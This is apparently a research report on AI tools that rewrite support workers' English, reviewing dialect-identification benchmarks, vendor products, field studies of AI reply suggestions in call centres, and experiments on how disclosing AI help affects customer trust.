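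The individual errors are more informative for a support desk. Before fine-tuning, Phi Silica changed a company's record on "obligations" into its record on debts, and it changed A.A. into Al-Anon, a different organisation. Fine-tuning fixed the second error. But the fine-tuned model rewrote the list "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" as "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". Tadimeti and colleagues present this as an improvement in vocabulary. In a chat about spare parts it would be a serious mistake, because a part that can't replace another may still be compatible with it, and receiving an old part for a new one is not an upgrade.

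Other teams have used much the same method. In *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a rewriter for mobile phones on examples from a large model, so they didn't have to collect any from people. Grab's engineers had a large model produce about 10 million translations and trained a separate small model for each pair of languages. These models are 99% smaller than the large one and, by Grab's measure, 98% as effective. They still changed numbers, so Grab added its check.

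A company training a rewriter for support workers would need drafts matched with better versions. It could pay editors to correct real drafts, or use software to make good messages worse. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI email assistants, alters text in two separate ways. One adds mistakes typical of learners, which belong to no community of speakers. The other adds features that linguists have documented in particular varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English. A rewriter's training pairs need the same separation. If every pair both corrects the grammar and removes the Indian English, the model will learn to do both at once, and the company will not be able to offer grammar correction alone.

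### Can models tell one English from another?

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with more than 50,000 conversations in nine varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. The researchers had language models write conversations in American English and convert them into the other eight varieties, using rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar that native speakers had checked. The subject of each conversation stayed the same, so place names and currencies did not reveal the variety.

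Seventeen models then did two tasks. In one, they picked a conversation's variety of English from a list. In the other, they chose from several candidate replies the one that matched the conversation's variety. Even the best models were right only about 70% of the time. None reached an average of 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it in 33% of cases and labeled it American in 31%, while the largest Qwen3 model labeled it American in 69%. Models also tended to mislabel Philippine English as American, and Indian, Irish and Scottish English as British.

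Small models did much worse. Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, scored about 32% on identification. In the conversations with the most regional grammar, every smaller model scored lower than a program that always answered "British". Today's strongest models are newer than those in the study and may well do better. A rewriter that gets the customer's locale from a delivery address also does not have to identify it from the text.

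The model does have to know which words fit the customer's English, and even large models made mistakes when converting the conversations. They used the British "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", "organise" for Canadians, who generally write "organize", and British spelling for Filipinos, who follow American spelling. The right word can matter a good deal. "Pants" means underwear in Britain, so if a support worker tells a customer in Leeds that their pants have shipped, it would help if the model changed the word to "trousers".

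Fine-tuning helped on this task too. Training on the researchers' artificial conversations raised accuracy on the shortest ones from about 30% to about 90%. The improvement was smaller on text written by people, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3% across six varieties. A vendor that tests its rewriter only on artificial conversations could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

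The training examples also need care. Oh and colleagues found that an earlier project had illustrated a rule about verb tense by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum", but models that received the example learned to delete expressions of time. A rewriter that did this would remove "by Tuesday" from the message to Leeds.

A good locale adjustment also avoids imitating a native speaker. Native speakers of six varieties compared assistant replies that used the full range of local grammar with replies that used only the features the researchers' annotators considered suitable for an assistant. They preferred the restrained replies in about 81% of comparisons and the fuller ones in about 4%. They objected to informal touches such as "youse" and the filler word "like". The raters were judging an AI assistant, so they might allow a human worker more freedom.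 Still, the result favours version B, which changes a few words, over a version that tries to sound like a Yorkshire native.

### Weaker drafts may get weaker rewrites

Models may give the least help to workers with the weakest English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built a collection of requests called FABLE to measure how the quality of someone's English affects the answers they get. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at several levels of skill. The levels covered content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling, each on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 openly available models, and another model marked the answers out of 5.

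Models generally gave better answers when the English was better. A one-point improvement on one of these scales went with a modest gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer, compared with only about 0.21 points for making the model ten times larger. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over into the answers, which is encouraging for fluency correction. Poor organisation and limited vocabulary did, so a model might correct the spelling in a confused draft but leave the message confused.

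FABLE varied the quality of the English across the whole request, but in a support tool only the worker's draft varies, because the company writes the rewriting instruction once, in good English. The quality of the content and vocabulary also made less difference for requests to edit or criticise a text than for other requests. The clumsy English came from a model translating Chinese, so it may not resemble what support workers in Manila or Pune type, and the AI marker agreed only moderately with human markers. Still, a company could easily check for the problem by comparing error rates for its strongest and weakest writers, since an average across all workers would hide any difference.

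### Who approves the rewrite in products on sale

Most publicly described products let the worker decide whether to use a rewrite. LivePerson, which sells messaging software to companies, puts a magic-wand button in the worker's text box. The worker clicks it to improve the text's grammar, spelling or general quality, and can ask for up to three rewrites of a phrase. Before sending, the worker can switch between the original and the new wording. The feature fully supports English and has experimental support for eight other languages.

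Talkdesk, which makes software for contact centres, sells a one-click tool aimed more at tone. According to Stephen (2024), in *Talkdesk Launches a One-Click "AI Rewriter" Solution for Contact Center Agents*, workers write most of a reply themselves and use the tool to make it professional, friendly or empathetic, to suit the customer's mood. It works in chats, emails and text messages. Adding sympathy that the worker didn't write changes a message more than correcting a verb does, because the customer may take it as evidence of how the worker feels.

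Language IO's *Superpower #3* describes a more automatic process. Before a message is sent, the company's software turns slang, fragments and typing errors into plain sentences, applies the client's approved terms and translates the result. The company says that workers can stop proofreading and that clients can stop rejecting applicants over their written English. It doesn't say whether workers see the cleaned message before the customer does. It also claims that handling time falls but gives no figures, and the large field study of AI in support work studied suggested replies, not rewriting. Language IO's *November 2025 Fintech Case Study* (2025) adds that the software works inside the chat window of Zendesk, a widely used support system, and chooses a translation model for each pair of languages.

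The purest example of locale adjustment is Saassle Software's *British English Comment Converter*, a Zendesk add-on that changes American English into British, Australian or New Zealand English. The developer created it because AI tools usually wrote replies in American English, which sounded wrong to customers elsewhere, so the text it corrects may well have come from another model. Its page lists fewer than five installations, so there is little evidence that many companies share the need the developer saw.

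| Product | What starts the rewrite | Who approves it | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LivePerson | Worker clicks a wand | Worker, who can compare both versions | Not stated |
| Talkdesk | Worker clicks once | Apparently the worker | Not stated |
| Language IO | Software cleans the message before translation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Saassle Software | Worker clicks before sending | Worker | Not stated; may not use a language model |

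None of the vendors states a model size, so it is unclear how many support desks already use small models for this. The vendors' descriptions also don't mention a notice to the customer, who presumably sees an ordinary message under the worker's name. Baheux and Klepper advise developers of translated support chats to make the use of AI clear before the conversation starts. They argue that customers who know about the translation will be more forgiving when it goes wrong. That argument is stronger for a tool that might produce version C than for one that produces version A, where there is little to forgive.

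### Software that softens the customer's words

The same technique can also rewrite the messages workers read. *ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that rewrites customers' hostile messages in a milder tone while keeping whatever the worker needs to act on. Jo and Seo designed it to reduce workers' stress, which they say makes workers less efficient and customers less satisfied. Indian call-centre workers who listened to insults throughout their shifts would probably have welcomed something similar.

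Rewriting a customer's message can also change its meaning. "Answer me today or I'm telling my bank to take the money back" could become "I would appreciate a reply today", and the worker would not know that the customer had threatened to dispute the payment. A worker who doesn't realise how angry a customer is may also reply too cheerfully. If the support desk uses an automatic rewriter as well, neither person reads what the other typed, and each may blame the other for a misunderstanding that the software caused. Letting the worker click to see the customer's original message would reduce this risk without forcing anyone to read every insult.

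## A study of 5,172 support workers given AI suggestions

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a software company that gave some of its support workers an AI assistant. They had the text of three million chats by 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, and measured the quality of the English as well as the speed of the work. The assistant suggested replies but did not rewrite drafts, so the results combine the effects of better English and better answers.

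### The company and its assistant

The company is a Fortune 500 firm that sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name it, but one of their instructions to a language model for sorting chats by topic mentions the Intuit customer support team.

About 80% of the workers were in the Philippines and 11% in the United States. Some worked for the company and others for four outsourcing firms, with offices in places such as Cebu City and Reno, Nevada. They helped customers with payroll, taxes and lost passwords, and the average chat took 40 minutes. Each chat went to whoever was free, so workers in both countries served similar customers. Managers estimated that bonuses for speed and solved problems made up 20–40% of a typical worker's pay.

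The assistant was built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its supplier trained it further on past support chats, which were labelled with how long each took, whether the worker solved the problem and whether that worker was a top performer. During chats, it showed workers suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to technical documents. Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. They followed 38% of suggestions on average, counting replies that they typed themselves in nearly the same words. The assistant made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats.

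### Comparing early and late adopters

After a small pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers first needed a three-hour online training session, which only two of the supplier's employees taught, and the company had paid for a limited number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. On average, about 5% of a team's active workers had access in October 2020, and about 70% by January 2021.

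These delays made an estimate possible. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November and Ben gets it in February. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 issues resolved per hour to 2.5, while Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ben's gain of 0.2 shows roughly how much Ana would have improved anyway, so the assistant gets credit for the other 0.3. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison across all the workers at once, including many who never got access, with the equation

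y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of issues that worker i resolves per hour in month t, α_i is that worker's usual level, and δ_t covers anything that affected all workers that month, such as tax season. AI_it is 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before. X_it accounts for months of experience, ε_it is whatever remains unexplained, and β is the effect of the assistant.

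The method assumes that Ana and Ben would have improved at the same pace without the assistant. That could be wrong, because managers chose who went first and might have picked people who were about to improve. As a check, the researchers predicted each worker's access from the date the first person on their team got it, which depends less on any one worker's promise, and the estimated effect grew. The pilot assigned workers at random, but the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 workers who got the assistant with everyone who still lacked it. Those 22 gained 0.20 issues per hour.

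### Large gains for beginners, almost none for experts

In the main analysis, workers resolved 0.30 more issues per hour with the assistant, a 15% gain over the 1.97 they had been resolving before. Other statistical methods designed for tools introduced to workers at different times gave gains between 0.22 and 0.58, or roughly 11% to 29%, so 15% is a rough estimate. The estimate also leaves out part of the workforce, because the contractors did not always record whether workers had solved the problem. The first draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from April 2023, put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%, and those figures still circulate.

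Most of the gain was in speed. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved stayed near 82%, and customers were no more willing to recommend the workers than before.

The average hides a wide spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant arrived and divided them into fifths:

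| Earlier performance | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 |

The lowest fifth improved by 36%. The gains also shrank with experience. Workers in their first month resolved 0.71 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

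After getting the assistant, the best workers solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and received slightly lower customer satisfaction scores. The researchers suggest that the AI's proposed replies distracted these workers, or that the workers accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. A tool that only rewrote an expert's English would leave the substance of the reply alone, unless it changed a careful "should" into "will".

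### Scoring the English

The researchers had Gemini Pro, a Google model, read only what the worker wrote in each chat and score it from 1 to 5 for both comprehensibility and native fluency. Text scored low on comprehensibility if its errors got in the way of understanding, and high if it had no significant errors. The native fluency score was the model's judgement of whether the writer was a native speaker of American English. The researchers instructed the model to look for American vocabulary and idioms "rather than other dialects", references that fit American culture, and the command of language that a highly educated native speaker would have.

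Fluency correction should mainly raise the first score, and locale adjustment the second. The assistant raised both:

| Score | All workers | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Native American fluency | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.16 |

The quarter-point gain in comprehensibility was large for workers who already wrote well. Before they had the assistant, the middle half of the scores lay between 4.28 and 4.67, so the gain was more than half the width of that range.

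American workers' native fluency scores rose by 0.16 points when they got the assistant. They presumably sounded American already, so the score must partly measure polish. If polish added the same amount in the Philippines, only about 0.09 points of the gain there came from sounding more American.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the model's scores by having two people rate 100 chats for each measure. For native fluency, the raters' average was 4.22 and the model's was 4.29. For comprehensibility, the raters' average was 4.40 and the model's was 4.31. Neither difference was statistically significant. But similar averages do not show that the raters and the model agreed on individual chats. If the model gives one chat a 5 and another a 3, and a person gives them the opposite scores, both averages are 4.

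Correct Philippine English lowers a worker's native fluency score, even when the scoring is accurate. The researchers' example is "have a blessed day", a common sign-off among Filipino workers, which they call grammatical and fully comprehensible. A worker who stopped using it would probably score higher, though it had confused no customers. The scorer may also miss much Philippine English, since Oh and colleagues found that language models tend to mistake it for American English.

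The comprehensibility scores are limited in a different way because Gemini gave them, not customers. "I will check your account for a while" contains no obvious error and could earn a 5, even though an American is likely to misread it, and so could a fluent message with the wrong tax deadline. Gemini may also give higher scores to text that another language model wrote. The scores cover everything the worker sent, including pasted suggestions, so they measure the English that customers read but don't show that anyone in Cebu City learned to write differently.

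### Politer customers, who probably were not told

Customers in these chats sometimes swore at workers or typed in capitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another language model to rate the tone of each side's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' messages averaged 0.14 over the whole study, and workers' access to the assistant raised customers' scores by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Workers' scores hardly changed because they were already close to 0.9.

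Customers also asked for a manager less often. The researchers' month-by-month estimates show a gradual fall of almost 25% from a starting rate of about 6% of chats. Their estimate for the whole period is a fall of 0.9 percentage points.

Customers' better mood has several possible explanations. Chats were shorter, and the supplier had trained the assistant to favour replies that expressed empathy. The more American phrasing may also have made some customers think they were talking to an American. Workers in Indian call centres described customers who turned abusive once they guessed the worker was in India, and if something similar happened here, part of the politeness depended on a mistake. Comparing customers' tone towards Philippine and American workers would help to settle this, since a hidden location cannot explain better manners towards workers in the United States, but the researchers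 report separate results for the two countries only for the language scores.

Only the workers could see the assistant's suggestions, and the study does not mention any notice to customers. Customers probably did not know about the assistant, although the company's terms may have included a general statement. The improvement in tone therefore came from help that was probably undisclosed, and it cannot show how the same customers would have reacted to a label. Laboratory experiments have tested reactions to labels more directly.

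### When the assistant stopped working

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Such failures let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether workers had learned from the suggestions or merely copied them. If they had only copied, their chats should have gone back to the old length whenever the suggestions disappeared.

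During these outages, when no suggestions appeared, workers who had only recently got the assistant were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for about three months were. The gains appeared among workers who had followed many suggestions from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them. This fits the idea that people learned by trying the suggested wording and seeing how customers responded.

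The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests, because large outages were rare and the estimates vary widely. In some of the later estimates, chats are more than eight minutes shorter, while in the last they are two minutes shorter, which could be chance. Chats in this comparison had also been getting shorter before the assistant was introduced, so some of the later improvement may have happened without it.

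The study also leaves unclear what workers learned. The outage test measured the length of chats, not the quality of the English, so it cannot show whether workers who had seen hundreds of American phrasings began to use them unprompted. Workers could learn from rewrites they review, but they have nothing to learn from if automatic rewriting hides the final message.

### Better words or better answers?

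The study cannot separate the effect of fluent English from the effect of knowing what to say, because the suggestions supplied both. Knowledge probably mattered. Chats about payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats, became about 10% shorter, while those about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter. Chats also shortened more when the individual worker had seldom met the problem. A worker who has never set up a child support deduction from an employee's wages needs to find the procedure, which correcting the grammar of their reply would not provide.

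An automatic rewriter might still improve workers' English more than the suggestions did, because it processes every message, while these workers ignored most suggestions. But there is no basis for applying the 15% figure to a tool that only changes wording, and vendors who cite the study to sell one would be using a result from a different product.

The assistant also predates ChatGPT, and current models would presumably offer useful suggestions in more than 60–70% of chats. They can answer many customers without a worker, so the study is a weak guide to how many people will keep these jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, with the assistant, the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work, but they had no data on wages.

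Workers could ignore the suggestions, but those who preferred to write alone might have lost part of their bonus. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many people meet them, so targets could rise to match the speed of workers who used the assistant. The best workers had another reason to object because the supplier used their chats to train the tool, which brought beginners closer to their level. The researchers ask whether companies should pay for that contribution.

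Some workers did seem to benefit, as those with the assistant were less likely to leave. This was especially true in their first six months, when the chance of leaving fell from 25% to about 15%. This result is less certain than the others because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

In a later experiment, workers were chosen at random to get an AI assistant, so managers did not decide who got it first. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 workers who answered customers of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover about 2.56 million chats,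 including those from the four weeks before the trial. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba.

Access to the assistant cut the time workers needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' average rating rose by 0.042 points from 3.46 on a five-point scale. That gain is tiny, but workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Because access was assigned at random, the researchers could scale up the result to estimate the effect of using the assistant, which was a gain of 0.184 points.

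Workers did not solve more problems with the assistant. Across all the data, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, and the assistant made no measurable difference to that rate. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules limit what a worker may offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. Customers were happier with the chats even though their issues were no more likely to be resolved, so a company that judges a rewriter by its ratings could overestimate how well it solves problems.

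Customers also sent shorter, simpler messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes". They may have needed to explain less, or may have gone along with whatever the worker proposed. As in the American study, only workers could see the suggestions, and the researchers do not mention any notice to customers.

The trial also provides evidence about how carefully people review a model's suggestions. Workers sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, and the unedited share grew over the four weeks while the edited share stayed flat. They were only slightly more likely to use a suggestion when its diagnosis matched the one they recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated fifth of workers used 40% of suggestions that matched and 37% of those that did not. A company that relies on workers to catch an AI rewriter's mistakes should expect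 them to miss some.

Low-rated workers again gained the most. Access raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest fifth by 0.28. The first figure may be too high. People picked out for a bad month tend to do better in the next one even without help, but the estimate is about as large as the whole rise in these workers' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that none of the rise was ordinary recovery.

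The researchers blame multitasking for the top workers' results. Top workers who used the assistant spent more time in other customers' chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. A rewriter that saves a few seconds per message could have the same effect if workers or their managers fill that time with another chat.

The Taobao chats were in Chinese, so the trial cannot show what happens when a model adapts one country's English for customers in another. But it used random assignment, and it confirms that AI help can improve customers' impressions without improving the outcome.

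Zhang and Narayandas ran another field experiment on AI suggestions for chat workers. According to Ni and colleagues, the workers replied faster and customers' mood improved, apparently because the messages became more empathetic and informative. A Harvard summary advises companies to use such tools selectively, for example when a customer is thinking of leaving.

Zhang and Narayandas also studied workers' mood in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, which looks at a meal delivery company where some people answered only chats and others also dealt with customers in other ways. AI help improved the mood of those who only answered chats, especially newer and weaker workers. It made the others feel worse, which the researchers attribute to the rest of their work seeming harder in comparison with the assisted chats. A worker in Manila might also feel worse if a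 model corrects their typed English all morning and they then spend the afternoon on the phone without help.

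## Experiments on second-language errors and on admitting AI help

The customers in the American and Alibaba studies could not see the AI suggestions, so their ratings don't show what they would have thought of a labelled message. Researchers can test this in experiments by showing two groups the same words and telling only one that software helped. But the participants in these experiments mostly judged strangers, professors or job applicants, and a customer who wants a refund may care less about who wrote the reply.

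### Blaming the writer or the circumstances

A customer who reads "Your refund have arrived" may decide that the writer is careless, or is typing quickly in a second language. Psychologists call the first judgement a dispositional attribution, because it blames something about the person, and the second a situational attribution. Customers who make the first judgement will probably rate the worker lower than those who make the second.

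According to *Reviews via Mobile*, Vignovic and Thompson (2010) found that readers of cross-cultural email judged spelling and grammar mistakes less harshly when a cue suggested that the writer came from another culture. In another experiment, the line "Sent from my iPhone" similarly made errors less damaging to the sender's professional image. Both cues give the reader a reason to excuse the mistakes. A call-centre alias removes such a reason, so customers might judge a worker's grammar mistake more harshly if she goes by "Susan" than if she goes by her own name, Sangita.

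In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, 83 native English speakers in the United States read replies to an advertisement for a housemate and judged the writers on social and academic criteria. The same reply appeared with no errors, with typing errors, or with grammatical slips such as "your" for "you're". The participants' own personalities influenced how they reacted to the errors. People probably care more about a future housemate's habits than about a support worker's.

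Imperfect English seems to put a worker at a little less of a disadvantage in a chat than in person. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018) found that multinational teams whose members differed widely in fluency were worse at recognising who was competent, and performed worse as a result. These effects were stronger in teams that met face to face than in teams that worked through computers.

*Medical and health science students' interpretation of miscommunication in simulated scenarios* asked students who was at fault when a doctor and patient misunderstood each other. Blame was split almost the same way whichever of the two was the second-language speaker. When it was the patient, 48% of 58 answers blamed the patient and 45% the doctor. When it was the doctor, 48% of 50 answers blamed the patient and 44% the doctor. However, the two scenarios also swapped the genders of the doctor and patient, and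 a doctor has an authority that a support worker lacks.

All of this research concerns errors or limited fluency, so it doesn't show how an American would judge correct Indian English such as "do the needful".

### When readers think software translated the message

The experiment most like an offshore support chat comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues' *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations* (2014). They paired each of 32 American students with a native Mandarin speaker in a separate room, and the partners could communicate only by typing. One partner had a map with a route and had to guide the other, who had a slightly different map with no route. In half the pairs, the Mandarin speakers typed in English. In the other half, they wrote in Chinese and Google Translate converted their messages into English. They couldn't preview the translation,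 much as in automatic rewriting.

The researchers told half of the Americans that software was translating their partner's messages, and the other half that their partner was typing in English, regardless of which was true. Everyone knew that the partner's native language was Mandarin, so any difference between the two groups came from beliefs about the software.

Americans who believed in the translation blamed their partner less for misunderstandings, with an average of 1.28 on a seven-point scale against 1.64 among the rest. Both figures are low because participants mainly blamed the task itself. The difference in their overall impression of the partner was larger, at 5.21 against 4.42. Other ratings depended on whether the belief was true:

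| Average rating out of 7 | Partner typed English; reader knew | Partner typed English; reader believed software translated it | Software translated; reader believed partner typed English | Software translated; reader knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of messages | 4.54 | 5.69 | 5.01 | 4.45 |
| Quality of the collaboration | 3.86 | 5.06 | 4.60 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to work together again | 3.27 | 4.97 | 4.00 | 4.02 |

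The highest ratings came from Americans who wrongly thought they were reading translations. Gao and colleagues suspect that these people expected garbled text and were pleasantly surprised by a student's ordinary English.

The last two columns are the relevant comparison for a company that already uses software and is deciding whether to admit it. When software translated the messages, telling the Americans about it improved none of the three ratings. Those who knew rated clarity and quality lower, but the differences could be chance. With only about eight Americans in each column, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

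Telling readers about the software can therefore help a worker, because readers may blame it even for the worker's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues even suggest that a translation tool might exaggerate its influence to make people kinder to each other. They acknowledge that people who depend on translation could lose out to those who only seem to.

An honest notice is more useful when the rewriter changes a worker's meaning. If it turns a prediction into a promise and the parcel comes late, a customer who knows about the software can at least wonder whether the worker made that promise. But machine translation in 2014 made obvious errors, while today's rewriters mostly produce smooth sentences, and readers who see nothing wrong with a message have no reason to excuse anyone.

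### Telling readers about the writer's background

Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022), in *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*, asked native English speakers to rate six email requests. Native English speakers wrote two, Chinese speakers wrote two in English, and software translated two from Chinese. Readers misjudged the senders' social intentions more often in the translations than in the Chinese speakers' own English, and they liked the translated emails and their senders less. A polite Chinese invitation can say that the writer will be angry if the guest doesn't come, which sounds like a threat in English even when every word is translated correctly.

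Some readers were also told about the sender's first language and any use of translation software. They rated both the emails and the senders more favourably. Because they learned both facts together, it isn't clear which one helped. A support company would have to decide separately whether to disclose each.

Telling people about someone's background can also do harm. Lim and colleagues cite a field experiment in which employers called back applicants with foreign-sounding names less often, despite equal education and experience. In another, people looking for a roommate were less likely to answer someone with an ethnic name than someone with a common American one, even though both wrote grammatical English and had the same qualifications. Lim and colleagues' own readers may have been kinder because they were only rating emails, while the employers and roommate seekers were choosing whom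 to deal with.

Support customers are somewhere in between, because they usually can't choose the worker but can give a low rating or demand someone else. Disclosing the worker's location might lead one customer to forgive an unfamiliar phrase and another to complain about stolen jobs, as callers to Indian call centres did.

Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by Hale and Eleta in which Americans, acting as customers, looked at reviews of a tour, some in English and some that software had translated from Spanish. About 70% of participants read none of the translated reviews, and people were less likely to book a tour that had them. This may reflect convenience as much as distrust, since a tourist with plenty of English reviews can skip the others. A customer locked out of an account needs to read whatever the support worker sends, so the result may not apply to support chats.

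### Suspicion without a label

Readers often guess that AI helped even if nobody says so. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, recruited 219 pairs of online workers to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. They randomly gave individual participants access to Google's short suggested responses, called "smart replies". Participants could not see whether a message they received was a smart reply. Access to the suggestions increased the number of messages per minute by 10%, and about 14% of all messages sent were smart replies.

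Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated the partner. But actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in their guesses (a correlation of 0.22). Many people therefore thought worse of a partner who had typed every message, or didn't notice when a partner had used smart replies.

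Dislike may also have caused some of the suspicion. Someone who gets curt, generic answers might first find their partner unfriendly and then conclude that a machine wrote the answers. Hohenstein and colleagues did not randomly assign people to be suspicious, so they describe the link between suspicion and dislike as a correlation.

The researchers assigned access to smart replies at random, so they could measure the effect of actual use more reliably. When a partner used more smart replies, people rated that partner as more cooperative, felt closer to them, and wrote more positive messages themselves. Similarly, customers in the American field study became politer after workers got an AI assistant.

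A second experiment, with 291 pairs, varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative smart replies made conversations more negative than positive ones did, but nearly all of this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the smart replies from the analysis. Seeing the suggestions had little effect on what people wrote themselves.

Hiding the AI tool does not protect a worker who doesn't use it, even if AI help works best when customers don't notice it, as these results might suggest to a manager. Someone in Manila who types "I completely understand your frustration" by hand may still sound like a machine to a suspicious customer. If the company marked messages that AI had changed, and customers believed the marks, they might give that worker more credit for the unmarked ones.

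### What an admission costs

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust. It describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell each time someone disclosed using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, call this the "transparency dilemma". This report calls it the disclosure penalty, meaning the fall in trust or ratings when people learn that someone used AI.

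*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of the effect sizes. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. People who knew AI well and used it often also lost trust. People with a favourable view of technology lost slightly less.

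Schilke and Reimann argue that the penalty arises because people expect human effort in writing and thinking. People see work that skips this effort as less legitimate, meaning that it breaks an unwritten rule about how people should do the job. The researchers' follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, develops this explanation. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) offers a similar account, in which readers treat a text as evidence of its author's feelings and effort.

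This explanation applies better to a professor who has AI do the grading than to a support worker who has it fix spelling. Students may think reading their essays is the professor's job. A customer with a missing parcel wants the worker to find it, and may not care how much effort went into the wording of the reply. But if the message is an apology, that effort may be part of what the customer wants.

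According to Glessmer (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a person who disclosed AI help less than they trusted an AI working alone. If support customers react the same way, they could trust a chatbot more than a worker whose messages are labeled as AI-assisted, perhaps because they don't expect human effort from a chatbot.

In a small experiment reported in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, Diamond (2024) showed 26 people 18 short messages about things like films, gossip and plans to meet. Each message randomly carried a note that AI had helped write it, a note that AI had not, or no note. Participants rated from 0 to 10 the tone, the clarity and how well the writer conveyed their intent. The notes made no statistically significant difference to any of these ratings.

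Messages with the AI label scored 0.33 points lower for clarity than those with the "no AI" label, but the uncertainty ranged from a drop of 0.84 to a gain of 0.18, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty. Most participants were university students in science and technology, who may like AI more than most people do. Diamond also didn't ask about trust, and a customer could find "your refund will arrive on Friday" clear but still doubt it because of a label.

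The penalty may also depend on how many other people disclose. Diamond summarises research by Jakesch and colleagues on the profiles of Airbnb hosts. When every profile carried an AI label, people trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile was human-written. When only some profiles carried the label, trust in those hosts fell significantly. A support company that labels its chats while its competitors don't might therefore lose trust, and that loss might shrink or disappear if they all labelled theirs. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others, but less reason to fear a rule that applies to everyone.

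### Correcting the grammar or writing the message

A rewriter that changes "have" to "has" does much less than a model that composes the whole reply, so readers may mind it less. In an experiment that Diamond describes, Liu and colleagues told people that an email was written without AI, with some AI help or entirely by AI. The more AI people believed was involved, the less they trusted the email.

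In a preregistered study of 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested a similar difference by comparing three kinds of author across two kinds of text. Participants thought worse of a message whether AI had created all of it or only assisted the writer. Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, but trust still fell, according to Ober. Calling AI "just a tool" doesn't prevent the drop in trust either, according to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*.

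Readers may doubt a statement that AI made only minor corrections. Students have an obvious motive to say that ChatGPT only fixed their commas, so a reader may suspect that it did more. Simply including a label can also make the AI's role seem larger than it was. People don't usually disclose that they used spell-check, so a customer who sees a notice about AI may assume that the software made significant changes.

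News readers' responses were more varied, and not every disclosure lowered their trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared articles that AI had edited with articles that it had partly written, and one-line notices with detailed ones. Unlike support customers, news readers can get the same story elsewhere, but the study suggests that companies should test specific notices rather than assume that all of them reduce trust equally.

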